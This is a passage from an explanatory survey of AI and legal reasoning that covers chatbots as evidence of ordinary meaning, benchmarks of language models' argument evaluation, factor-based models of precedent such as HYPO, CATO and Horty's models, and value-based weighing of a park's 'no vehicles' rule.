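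In the second case, *Deleon*, a robber pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery that lasted about a minute. The US sentencing guidelines prescribe a harsher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked Claude twice what this phrase means and got two slightly different answers, so he asked three chatbots ten times each. The 30 replies mostly described restraint by physical force, touch or an object. This seems to count against saying that the robber restrained the cashier, but an argument from precedent defeated this argument from ordinary meaning, because the court's earlier decisions required it to hold that he had.

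A judge who asks a chatbot what a word ordinarily means treats it somewhat like an expert witness on English. Argument from expert opinion is also a scheme, and its critical questions include whether the expert knows the subject and has a sound basis for the opinion. Newsom's main answer is that language models learn from a very wide range of everyday writing, from novels to comment threads.

Waldon and colleagues object that everyday writing is only the first part of a chatbot's training. Developers then train the system on pairs of requests and suitable responses, many of which researchers wrote for the purpose or generated from templates, and later on ratings of its answers, which may reward being helpful or inoffensive rather than describing usage accurately. To show the difference, Waldon and colleagues asked an older OpenAI system that had only the first kind of training for a haiku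 about a university football team. It continued the request as if it were part of a competition notice, promising the winners a free pass to the next game. GPT-4o, which has had the later training, wrote a haiku. The later training therefore enables a chatbot to answer a judge's question, but it also moves the chatbot away from the everyday writing that was supposed to make the answer reliable.

This objection is an undercutter. It gives no reason to think that a bicycle is not a vehicle, and the guardian can still support his premise with a survey. The objection also does not apply when a chatbot helps a judge find overlooked arguments, which is the use that Waldon and colleagues recommend. If a chatbot suggests checking the accident book, the suggestion is worth following regardless of how developers trained the chatbot.

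One reply to the objection is to compare chatbots' answers with people's. Tobia's survey asked 2,835 people which objects are vehicles, and Engel and McAdams found a way of prompting GPT that gave similar results. However, they chose the prompt by comparing several with the survey, which may explain part of the match. Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, had GPT-4o play each of the survey's participants, with realistic personal characteristics, and found no statistically significant difference between its answers and theirs. This is the best result for language models so far, but the survey had been public for years and may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

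In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found a worse match on another set of questions about legal interpretation. The correlation between language models' answers and people's was moderate at best, which they considered too weak for a field with such high stakes. Waldon and Schneider, who had already criticised Newsom's method, also worked on this study. Lee and Mouritsen, who favour searching large collections of text for evidence of usage, object that the survey ignores the context in which a word appears. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Engel and McAdams's percentages show how likely GPT is to say yes and don't directly measure how people understand "vehicle".

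Lawyers draw very different conclusions from this. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, asks the profession to approach Newsom's experiments with curiosity, while Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Pruss and Allen object even if a language model could match people's views closely, because deciding what a legal rule means and whom it covers involves values as well as facts about language.

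The park case supports at least part of their point. If a chatbot proved beyond doubt that people call children's bicycles vehicles, the guardian's second premise would be secure. But B attacks his conclusion, not that premise, so the conflict between the two arguments would remain unresolved until someone ranked them or found a fault in B.

### Keeping track of who attacks whom

Once the arguments are collected, the next step is to work out which of them survive. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tests whether language models can do this when a puzzle states every attack. In the simplest version, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying. The language model is told to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying, and has to decide whether to believe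 that the train is late. The correct answer is no. If Charlie says that Bob is lying, the answer becomes yes, because Charlie's testimony restores Alice's, just as the accident book restored the guardian's argument.

The researchers could make the chain any length and always knew the right answer, which is yes for an odd number of witnesses and no for an even number. They also varied the names and statements so that a system could not rely on puzzles it had seen before. With chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%, while always answering yes would have scored 52%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early system built for reasoning, solved all 75 puzzles it was given.

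Most of the systems accepted the first witness's account too readily. GPT-4o mini, for instance, accepted Alice's account over Bob's because nothing else supported Bob's claim, even though the instructions didn't require any such support. A lawyer would make the same mistake by ignoring the accident book until a second record confirmed it.

Branching puzzles were harder. In one, Bob and Charlie both say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's statement defeats Charlie's, but nothing defeats Bob's, so Alice's statement must be rejected. GPT-4o followed the chain from Dan to Charlie to Alice, left out Bob's statement and accepted Alice's. It answered correctly when the researchers listed the same statements in reverse order.

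The correct answer was no in 91% of the branching puzzles, so a program that always answered no would have beaten all six systems tested on the full set. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 87%. The researchers tested o1-preview only on 262 puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude had got wrong. It made 22 mistakes, each time accepting a first witness it should have rejected.

All these systems are old, and Steging and colleagues expected that newer ones might solve the puzzles. Even a perfect score would measure only the last step of a legal argument, because the puzzles state who attacks whom and treat all witnesses as equally credible. In the park case, someone first has to think of the accident book and decide whether it outweighs the parents' evidence.

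### Answering critical questions

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested whether newer language models can defend their own arguments. Nine systems gave verdicts, with reasons, on 200 moral dilemmas that had no clearly preferred answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the argument scheme behind the reasons and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The system being tested had to answer those questions.

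Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, marked the answers. They checked whether the claims were acceptable and relevant, and whether together they gave adequate grounds for the conclusion. They also marked each defence as a whole, including whether it dealt sufficiently with the questions. A system could do well with any verdict it could defend.

GPT-5.4 failed at least one criterion in 1% of its defences, and six other systems did so in 3% to 13%. Llama 3.3 failed in 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 55%. Hardly any answers were irrelevant. Failed defences usually made reasonable claims that together did not support the conclusion well enough. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones, but they contained more words such as "may" and "might" and more expressions of self-doubt. The systems contradicted themselves or dropped their original argument in only about 2% of the marked defences.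 More often, they weakened a claim when questioned about it.

The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in about 90% of cases, and a person settled the rest. For Claude and Llama they disagreed in roughly 30% of cases, so the figures for those two are less certain. Some of Llama's failures also came from badly formatted answers. Each judge also marked its own answers, but GPT-5.4 marked Claude about as strictly as Claude marked itself, and Claude's marks for GPT-5.4 matched nearly all of those GPT-5.4 gave itself.

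Henselmans and colleagues ran the test separately on the reasoning that came before each verdict and on the justification addressed to the reader. The reasoning was slightly easier to defend. In the eight systems with readable reasoning or reasoning summaries, the reasoning and the justification used different schemes in 20% to 42% of the dilemmas. For example, arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. A single language model classified all the schemes, so some of these differences may come from inconsistent classification.

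The method would also work for legal interpretation. A tester could identify the canon behind an output and ask that canon's critical questions, without needing an agreed answer to the case. This would test whether a language model can defend a disputed premise, something Prakken found missing from the early experiments. Some answers would be easier to mark than in ethics because anyone can look up, for example, whether the by-laws define "vehicle".

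The failure rates do not carry over to legal interpretation. In about 70% of cases the systems argued from values to a course of action, whereas a legal interpreter must work with statutes, precedents and recognised canons. A system might be good at defending moral choices and know little about the law, or the other way round. A tester who asks about one canon may also never raise a rival one. A language model could answer every question about the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" without having to address the purpose of the rule, so a legal version of the test would need an opponent who argues from other canons.

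Weakening a claim under questioning also means something different in law than in a moral discussion. Henselmans and colleagues accept that it can be a fair concession in a moral discussion, but their marks do not separate fair concessions from evasive ones. Suppose a legal dispute is about a small child's bicycle, and a language model first says that the rule covers bicycles and then, when questioned, adds "though perhaps not small children's". It has conceded the only point in dispute. That may be acceptable in advice, but a draft judgment has to decide the point.

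## Consistency with decided cases

Neither side in the dispute over Tom's bicycle could win until someone ranked their arguments. An earlier decision can supply the ranking. Suppose a court once allowed a child's scooter into the park because it endangered nobody, although people ordinarily call a scooter a vehicle. That court put the rule's purpose above the word's ordinary meaning. If its decision is binding, a later court that wants to keep Tom out has to distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference between the cases that justifies a different result.

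Lawyers call an earlier decision that bears on a new case a precedent. In common law countries such as England and the United States, courts must follow a binding precedent or distinguish it. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* points out that courts in civil law countries also have to work out what past decisions imply, though possibly in other ways. Precedential constraint is the condition under which earlier decisions force the outcome of a new case. Researchers in AI and Law have defined it exactly, mostly with examples from American trade secrets law, where a company (the plaintiff) sues a rival (the defendant) for misusing its confidential information.

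### HYPO's three steps

Two cases can have very different facts and still be alike in law. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car, because all of them were dangerous but didn't look it. HYPO, the trade secrets program from the 1980s, therefore compares cases on dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case that can favour one side more or less strongly. For example, the more outsiders a plaintiff has told about its secret, the weaker its claim. HYPO had 13 dimensions and 33 cases. Some dimensions can favour only one side. A bribe to the plaintiff's employee helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant.

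*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) shows the program generating arguments about a power pack for automatic doors. Crown, which made the power pack, had disclosed information about it to a few outsiders.

1. *Cite.* For the defendant, HYPO cites *Midland-Ross*, where a plaintiff that had disclosed its secrets to outsiders lost.
2. *Distinguish.* For Crown, HYPO replies that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders. It adds a counterexample, *Data General*, where the plaintiff won after telling 6,000.
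3. *Rebut.* For the defendant, HYPO answers that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret, and Crown's had not.

HYPO can also change the facts to test an argument. If Crown's outsiders had promised secrecy too, *Data General* would be the closer precedent and Crown's position would be much stronger. In the real dispute, the court relied on *Midland-Ross*, as HYPO had.

The program does not work out who should win. A language model's output can likewise contain all three steps and still leave the reader unsure whether the court was free to choose.

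### CATO's factors

CATO, a later program that taught students to argue from cases, replaced the dimensions with 26 factors. A factor is a recurring pattern of facts that favours one side in a type of dispute, and it is either present or absent. Five of them are enough for the example below:

- F4 (for the plaintiff): the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement.
- F6 (for the plaintiff): the plaintiff took security measures.
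- F21 (for the plaintiff): the defendant knew that the information was confidential.
- F10 (for the defendant): the plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders.
- F16 (for the defendant): anyone could learn the information by reverse-engineering, for instance by taking the product apart.

CATO also arranges the factors in a hierarchy. Factors support or weaken more general concerns, which bear on the legal issues that decide the case. For example, F21 supports the concern that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which bears on whether the two sides had a confidential relationship.

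The hierarchy helps a lawyer argue about how much a difference between cases matters. Suppose F21 is present in the new case but not in the precedent, which the plaintiff lost. The plaintiff can emphasise this difference if nothing in the precedent supported the same concern; otherwise, the defendant can downplay it.

### When a precedent forces the result

The philosopher John Horty defined two formal models of precedential constraint on the basis of factors. In his result model, a precedent forces a win for the same side if the new case is at least as strong for that side. This is so when two conditions hold:

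1. The new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent.
2. The new case has no factor against the winner that was absent from the precedent.

Horty's reason model also uses the court's stated reason, a set of factors it considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the other side. The second condition stays the same, but the first requires only that the new case has every factor in the court's reason. If the court relied on all the factors in the winner's favour, the reason model gives the same result as the result model, so *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special kind of reason model.

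The reason model is based on a ranking of reasons, in which U < V means that the set of factors V outweighs the set U. A precedent establishes U < V if U contains only losing-side factors that were present in the precedent, and V contains only winning-side factors, including every factor in the court's reason. A new decision is allowed if the ranking it establishes does not contradict the existing one, so no court may add V < U once U < V is settled. Prakken proves that, as long as the precedents do not contradict each other, checking the two conditions is enough to determine whether they force an outcome.

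In an example precedent with factors F4, F6 and F16, the plaintiff won because the court decided that the security measures (F6) outweighed the fact that anyone could have reverse-engineered the product (F16). The new case has F6, F21 and F16.

The result model allows either outcome in the new case, because F4 helped the plaintiff in the precedent and is missing now. The reason model requires a decision for the plaintiff, because the court's reason, F6, is present again and the only factor favoring the defendant, F16, was already in the precedent. The precedent ranked F6 above F16, so F6 and F21 together also outrank F16. A decision for the defendant would have to rest on F16, which would reverse that ranking.

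If the plaintiff has also disclosed the information to outsiders (F10), the court may distinguish the precedent, since no court has yet decided whether security measures outweigh such disclosure. The court doesn't have to distinguish it, and the plaintiff may still win.

| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| F4, F6, F21, F16 | plaintiff must win | plaintiff must win |
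| F6, F21, F16 | open | plaintiff must win |
| F6, F21, F16, F10 | open | open |
| F21, F16 | open | open |

### Distinguishing on a ground the court has rejected

Suppose a language model drafts a judgment for the defendant in the case with F6, F21 and F16. The draft distinguishes the precedent on the ground that a competent engineer could have learned everything by taking the product apart, and that the law should not protect what anyone can discover lawfully. The draft reads well and the principle is respectable, but it relies on F16, which the court in the precedent considered and found too weak to outweigh the security measures.

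A reader can catch the mistake by listing the factors that the draft gives for the defendant and crossing out those that were in the precedent. If nothing is left and the precedent's reason is present in the new case, the draft has not distinguished the precedent. The reader can check this without deciding how much reverse-engineering should matter.

The check also works when either side may win. If F10 is present, a judgment for the defendant is allowed, but only if its reason includes F10. A test that scores only outcomes would miss the error in a draft that finds for the defendant on F16 alone.

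A more careful draft might point out that the defendant in the precedent had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that this one has not. That argument works under the result model but not under the reason model, because the court never relied on the agreement (F4). Courts do argue this way, though. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the example of an old English doctrine under which employers were not liable when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided it by reading earlier cases as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

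If courts could always narrow precedents like this, their stated reasons would not bind anyone, and Mullins shows that the reason model would then be equivalent to the result model. He prefers to treat the practice as a limited form of overruling, which needs its own justification. On that view, a draft that relies on the missing agreement should state openly that it narrows the precedent and explain why the court may do so.

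One could try to avoid the problem by counting the missing agreement as a new factor for the defendant. Counting an absence as a factor is reasonable for some facts but not for others, as HYPO's treatment of bribes shows. CATO has a factor for taking no security measures, but none for having no nondisclosure agreement. In practice, if a judgment does not mention an agreement, a reader also cannot tell whether there was none or nobody raised the issue.

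### How well language models compare cases

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, gave six language models pairs of trade secrets cases, written as lists of four factors each. Each of the three tasks used 253 pairs. A program worked out the correct answers from fixed rules.

The first task was to list every distinction, meaning every factor for the precedent's winner that the new case lacked and every factor for the loser that only the new case had. All six systems scored 100%. The result model forces the outcome exactly when this list is empty, so these systems could in effect apply that formal model without error once someone had turned the facts into factors.

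For the second task, the systems also received the hierarchy and had to judge whether a given distinction could be emphasised or downplayed. This is harder because some factors support a concern only weakly, and a strong factor for the other side can block them. The five systems that reason before answering scored between 64.82% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92.09% (GPT-5). A version of Qwen3 that answers directly scored 30.04%.

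The last task combined these steps. The systems had to find all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay. The five reasoning systems scored between 11.46% and 33.99%, and the direct version of Qwen3 got none right. In one pair, gpt-oss-120b counted the two products being identical as a significant distinction, because it found nothing in the precedent that helped the plaintiff on the same issue. It overlooked that the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information.

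An answer to the last task counted as correct only if the whole list was correct, which makes low scores more likely. The reasoning version of Qwen3 judged distinctions correctly 79% of the time in the second task. If its errors were independent, it would get a full list of four right about 38% of the time, and it scored 34%. The same calculation gives about 72% for GPT-5, but it scored 23%, so it seems to have had trouble combining the steps or with harder pairs.

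Most of the systems also reasoned at greater length when they were wrong, so a long chain of reasoning is no sign that a comparison is right. In the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning for wrong answers and 3,081 for correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, used slightly fewer for wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the systems get stuck in unproductive loops. However, difficult pairs probably take longer and also cause more errors, and the averages cannot show which explanation is right.

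These results matter more for advocacy than for precedential constraint. In Horty's formal models, any new factor for the losing side, however trivial, allows a court to distinguish the precedent. The systems could find such factors but were poor at picking the ones worth arguing about. The newest system tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the scores should not be read as a measure of current systems.

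### Past decisions in the prompt

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on refund, warranty and similar requests instead of court cases. Each system received a written policy, a request and three past cases nearly identical to that request. The 65 requests were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

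In one of them, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes of showering. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work, but not minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six runs. The researchers then showed it records of three weaker requests, including one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. DeepSeek approved the guest's request every time when the records listed the weaker requests as approved, and never when they listed them as denied.

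Across all requests, changing the recorded decisions from "denied" to "approved" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Some of this increase would be appropriate if past decisions were binding, because a court that has granted a weaker claim should also grant a stronger one. The table compares DeepSeek's approval rates with what the past cases would require if they were binding. The comparison is rough because some of the past cases depend on a different rule of the policy than the request does.

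| Past cases | Recorded decision | Required if binding | Approved by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| weaker than the request | approved | approval | 76.7% |
| weaker than the request | denied | nothing | 32.1% |
| stronger than the request | approved | nothing | 40.0% |
| stronger than the request | denied | denial | 6.4% |

DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests when given no past cases. In the first and last rows, its approval rate moved in the direction precedent requires. In the middle rows, the past cases leave the decision open, but they still made approval less likely.

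But the past decisions were not binding here, because the systems were told to apply the written criteria. An instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced their effect on DeepSeek from 39.0 to 29.1 points without removing it. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. The larger systems, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no detectable tendency to do so. Not following past decisions is right for a refund desk with a written policy but would be wrong for a court bound by precedent. Nobody told these systems that the decisions were binding, so the experiment does not show whether they would follow precedent when they should.

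The facts of the past cases affected approvals even when no decisions were recorded. All six Claude and GPT systems approved fewer requests next to strong past cases than next to weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. For example, ten minutes of hot water may look like a minor inconvenience next to a flat with no water at all. In Horty's formal models, an undecided case cannot constrain anything, so this effect has no justification.

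Adding past cases to the prompt can lower a model's agreement with human annotators, which is a practical problem for legal products that retrieve similar cases this way. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with the annotators on 94.9% of the requests when it saw no past cases. When a search program picked the past cases and their recorded decisions were correct, its agreement fell by 15.4 points and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by 19.7 points.

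### Who picks the factors

Experts chose CATO's factors by hand, and their choices can change the outcome of a case. CATO gives the same rationale for F4 and F6, that the plaintiff took reasonable steps to protect its property. If its designers had merged them into one factor, nothing would be missing from the new case in the worked example, and the result model would force a win for the plaintiff. Splitting F6 into two factors, one for guards and one for passwords, could have the opposite effect. If the court in the precedent had relied on guards and the new plaintiff used only passwords, the reason model would leave the case open.

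Factors also ignore degree. A defendant might accept that the plaintiff took security measures but argue that they were weaker than those in the precedent. Unlike CATO's factors, HYPO's dimensions can represent this argument. Later formal models brought dimensions back, but it is often hard to say at what point a value starts to favour the other side. Prakken therefore proposes a version that requires only knowing which direction of change helps which side.

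A long list of factors also lets a lawyer distinguish nearly any unwelcome precedent, because the 26 factors allow about 67 million combinations. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) recommends comparing cases issue by issue, so that a factor can distinguish a precedent only on the issue it bears on. It estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would then be enough to settle every issue in trade secrets law, even under the result model.

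The objection is sound, so passing the test is always relative to a list of factors. But readers can at least inspect the list. A defendant who thinks that guards and passwords are different can say so, and a court can rule on the point. A language model that compares two cases in ordinary prose also treats only some differences as relevant, without necessarily telling the reader which ones.

Language models might pick up the experts' factors on their own. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for the factors in the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) of three small language models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a short passage contained a given factor. It worked almost perfectly for all 26 factors in all three models.

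However, a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in the passages did almost as well. For example, a sentence about specifications on "a shared drive with no access controls" reveals the lack of security measures through its wording. The activations may therefore reflect familiar phrases rather than the legal category. The passages were also two to four sentences long and generated by a language model, whereas real judgments contain several factors and disputed facts. Even if a factor can be read from the activations, the system may not use it when it answers.

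In the smallest of the three systems, the best single internal feature for F16 was also the best for F25 (the defendant actually reverse-engineered the product). A language model that confused the two could invent a distinction in the worked example or overlook a real one. Zhang and Ashley suggest checking whether shared features explain such mistakes, but they have not yet done so.

### When precedents conflict

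Horty's definitions work only if the decided cases are consistent, but real cases sometimes conflict. Suppose the court in the worked example follows the precedent and decides the case with F6, F21 and F16 for the plaintiff because of F6. Another court then gets a case with F6, F16 and F10. It could find for the defendant because of F10, but the judge signs a draft that gives F16 as the only reason. The earlier decisions rank security measures (F6) above reverse-engineering (F16), and this one ranks them in the opposite order. If later courts had to keep the whole body of decisions consistent, they could not decide any case.

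Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops Horty's suggestion that a court only has to avoid adding new contradictions. Suppose the next case has F6, F21, F16 and F10. The court may not find for the defendant on F16 alone, because that would rank F16 above F6 and F21 together. The first court ranked them the opposite way, and the bad decision did not rank F16 above the pair, since F21 was absent from that case. The court may find for the defendant on F16 and F10 together. It may also find for the plaintiff, as long as its reason includes F21, which the bad decision did not rank below anything.

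So either side can win, but a draft that relies on F16 alone or F6 alone still fails. Canavotto also proves that the court always has at least one permitted decision and that precedents never oblige it to decide both ways.

Lawyers would first ask which courts made the decisions and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, formalise the common law principle that the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Before applying it, they exclude decisions by courts with no authority over the court deciding the present case, and decisions overruled by a court with the power to do so. In England and Wales, for example, County Court decisions bind no court, and the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

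If the Court of Appeal made the earlier decisions in the example and the High Court made the bad one, the Court of Appeal's ranking prevails, and a High Court judge may find for the plaintiff on F6 alone. An output that cites all these decisions without their courts and dates does not give the judge enough information to resolve the conflict.

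## Weighing the values behind a rule

Horty's formal models take the ranking of reasons from past decisions and don't explain why a court ranked them that way. But the first judge to compare two reasons has no ranking to follow, and the park guardian has none either if no court has ruled on anything like Tom's bicycle. Researchers in AI and Law usually hold that an argument's strength comes from the value it serves, meaning a purpose or interest that the law protects.

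### Comparing cases by purpose

In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner argued that programs like HYPO left out the purposes that make a similarity between two cases matter. Their examples were disputes about wild animals. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. Post sued and lost, because he had not caught the fox. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707), Keeble kept a decoy pond to catch ducks for a living, and Hickeringill fired guns to scare them away. Keeble won, even though he had not caught the ducks either.

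The two cases look alike to anyone who asks only whether the plaintiff had caught the animal. They look different to someone who asks what each decision was good for. A ruling for Keeble protected a man's trade, while a ruling for Post would have invited a lawsuit over every fox that somebody had merely chased. (Keeble also owned the pond, so purpose is not the only difference.)

Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, traces a line of research on values in argument to Hafner and Berman. He notes that its formal models compare values either by rank or by number. This choice matters a good deal for Tom.

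### Ranking the values

In 2003 Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, added values to Dung's method of sorting arguments by their attacks. A value-based framework has five parts:

- a set of arguments
- a list of which arguments attack which
- a set of values
- a function that assigns to each argument the value it promotes
- a set of audiences, each with its own ranking of the values

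An argument that attacks another defeats it for a given audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher. An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments promote the same value, or if the audience has not ranked their values. Labelling the arguments in, out or undecided then works as before, but uses only the successful attacks.

Since the accident book turned up, the guardian can argue from safety that keeping small bicycles out protects people on foot. Tom's parents argue from family enjoyment that families with small children will get more out of the park if the children can ride there. Each argument attacks the other, and neither is decided without a value ordering, which is a ranking of the values behind them. If the town ranks safety above enjoyment, the parents' attack fails and Tom stays out, while the opposite ranking lets him ride in.

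Bench-Capon treats facts as if they promoted a value that every audience ranks first, because rejecting a fact for the sake of a value is wishful thinking. An audience therefore cannot dismiss the accident book on the ground that families matter more.

Some arguments also survive under every ranking. In an example that Bench-Capon takes from earlier writers, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin by accident and takes some from Carla's house while she is out. He argues that he needed it to save his life. The objection is that he infringed Carla's property rights, and the reply is that he did not if he compensates her. The reply and the objection both promote property, so the reply defeats the objection under every ranking. People can agree that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it, whether they put life or property first.

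The same structure could help Tom. If his father walks beside him and holds the saddle, Tom endangers nobody. This reply promotes safety, so it defeats the guardian's argument even for a town that ranks safety first. If an output includes a condition like this, the reader doesn't have to choose between values. But the guardian still needs the power to admit people on conditions, and a bare "no vehicles" rule may not give him that power.

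Each argument in Bench-Capon's framework promotes a single value, but a ban on bicycles might promote both safety and quiet. *Preference-based argumentation* generalises the framework to arguments with several values. A ranking of values also doesn't account for how much each value is affected. As long as the guardian's argument stands, a town that ranks safety first has to keep Tom out, whether he is likely to break someone's hip or only brush against their coat.

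### Putting numbers on the values

Robert Alexy, who wanted judges to write out every step from a rule to its application, also proposed a formula for weighing two principles against each other. It requires three estimates for each principle:

- *Interference* is how badly the principle would suffer if the other one prevailed: 1 for light, 2 for moderate, 4 for serious.
- *Abstract weight* is how important the principle is in general, on the same scale.
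- *Reliability* is how certain the assumptions behind the estimate of interference are: 1 for certain, ½ for plausible, ¼ for not evidently false.

The judge multiplies the three numbers for each principle, then divides the product for safety by the product for enjoyment. Safety prevails if the result is above 1, and enjoyment prevails if it is below 1. Alexy designed the formula for constitutional rights, where a result of exactly 1 leaves the legislature's choice standing. In the park example, people disagree about what the town chose, so a result of 1 doesn't decide the case.

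All the numbers in this table are invented. In the first row, small bicycles threaten safety only lightly, and the evidence of danger is only plausible, while a ban would certainly interfere moderately with family enjoyment.

| Estimates | Safety | Family enjoyment | Safety ÷ enjoyment | Children's bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 1 × 4 × ½ = 2 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 0.5 | admitted |
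| The danger is certain | 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 1 | tie |
| The danger is certain and moderate | 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 | kept out |

In the first row, safety loses even though its abstract weight is twice that of enjoyment. A ranking that always puts safety first could not give this result. Many people would think the result is right, because a slight and uncertain risk should not always override a definite benefit.

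But small changes can reverse the result. Raising either of the case-specific safety estimates by one step produces a tie, and raising both by one step keeps Tom out. Smaller increases are enough if the scale allows values in between. For example, an interference of 1.5 and a reliability of ¾ give safety a score of 4.5 against 4.

Numerical weights for values can be learned from past decisions. *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) describes a system that does this for trade secrets disputes. It uses four values: the plaintiff's property interest, the plaintiff's interest in confidentiality, fair competition, and everyone's freedom to use public information. People enter which facts affect which values, and the program learns how strongly by repeatedly adjusting the weights so that its predictions better fit the decided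 cases.

For a new case, the program builds a graph of arguments for and against each side. It balances the effects on the values and looks for precedents with a similar trade-off. It can compare the cases on one issue, such as whether the plaintiff kept its information secret, or weigh a weakness on one issue against a strength on another. It then uses the arguments to compute a confidence level, predicts the winner and writes out the argument. Grabmair (2017) reports in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* that the predictions were about as good as those of common machine-learning methods, which don't produce arguments. He had too few cases for a rigorous statistical test.

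Learned weights describe what courts have done, so if the courts have neglected competition, the weights will reflect that neglect. When the collection of cases is small, quite different weights may fit the decisions equally well, and choosing among them then requires a separate argument.

### A test of an output's value ordering

A value ordering can be inferred in the other direction as well, from answers to values. Bench-Capon and Sartor did this for courts when they built theories to explain sets of decided cases. A tester can do it for a language model by asking about several disputes in one park and noting which value each answer puts first. Suppose the answers are these:

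| Dispute | Answer | Implied ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Children want to cycle on the footpath | keep them out | safety above enjoyment |
| An ice-cream van with a loud chime wants to enter | let it in | enjoyment above quiet |
| The gardeners may drive a noisy petrol cart or a silent electric one that walkers do not hear coming | the electric one | quiet above safety |

Each answer seems sensible on its own, but together they form a cycle in which safety outranks enjoyment, enjoyment outranks quiet, and quiet outranks safety. Bench-Capon requires an audience's preferences to be transitive, so safety would have to outrank itself. No audience has such a ranking, so the three answers cannot all rest on one value ordering.

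They may still be defensible, because the disputes can differ in degree. Suppose safety has an abstract weight of 4, enjoyment 2 and quiet 1. If the petrol cart's noise is serious (4) and certain (1), quiet scores 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If the electric cart is slow, and its danger is therefore light (1) and only plausible (½), safety scores 1 × 4 × ½ = 2. Quiet then outweighs safety in this dispute, even though safety has the highest abstract weight, and the results for the bicycle and the van can stay the same.

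A tester can therefore write disputes in which both values suffer equally and the evidence is equally good, so that only the abstract weights matter. A cycle is then an error under the formula too, because three numbers cannot each be larger than the next in a circle. Alternatively, the tester can let the disputes differ and check whether the output gives the difference that explains the change. An output passes if it recommends the electric cart because the cart moves at walking pace, but not if it just calls quiet "paramount" a page after calling safety paramount.

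The same check works on pairs of cases. Suppose one output admits Tom because families come first, and another refuses Anna, on the same kind of bicycle, because safety comes first. The different ranking is explained if Anna wanted to ride on market day, when the path is crowded, but not if the cases differ only in the child's name.

The tester has to read the reasons as well as the answers. If an output keeps Tom out because people call a bicycle a vehicle, the tester learns nothing from the answer about how the model weighs safety, but may learn something about how it weighs predictability, the value that following the ordinary meaning serves. Somebody also has to decide which value each argument promotes, and careful readers may disagree. A language model could also pass with a terrible ordering of values if it applied that ordering consistently, for example by always putting tidy lawns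 above preventing injuries to walkers.

### How language models weigh text and purpose

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025; updated August 2026) measures one such trade-off, between a rule's text and its purpose. It covers five experiments and 13 language models. The rules banned vehicles from a park, dogs from a restaurant, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. Each rule came with four cases, which broke both its text and its purpose, only the text, only the purpose, or neither. Under the dog rule, a well-behaved service dog breaks only the text, and a squawking parrot breaks only the purpose.

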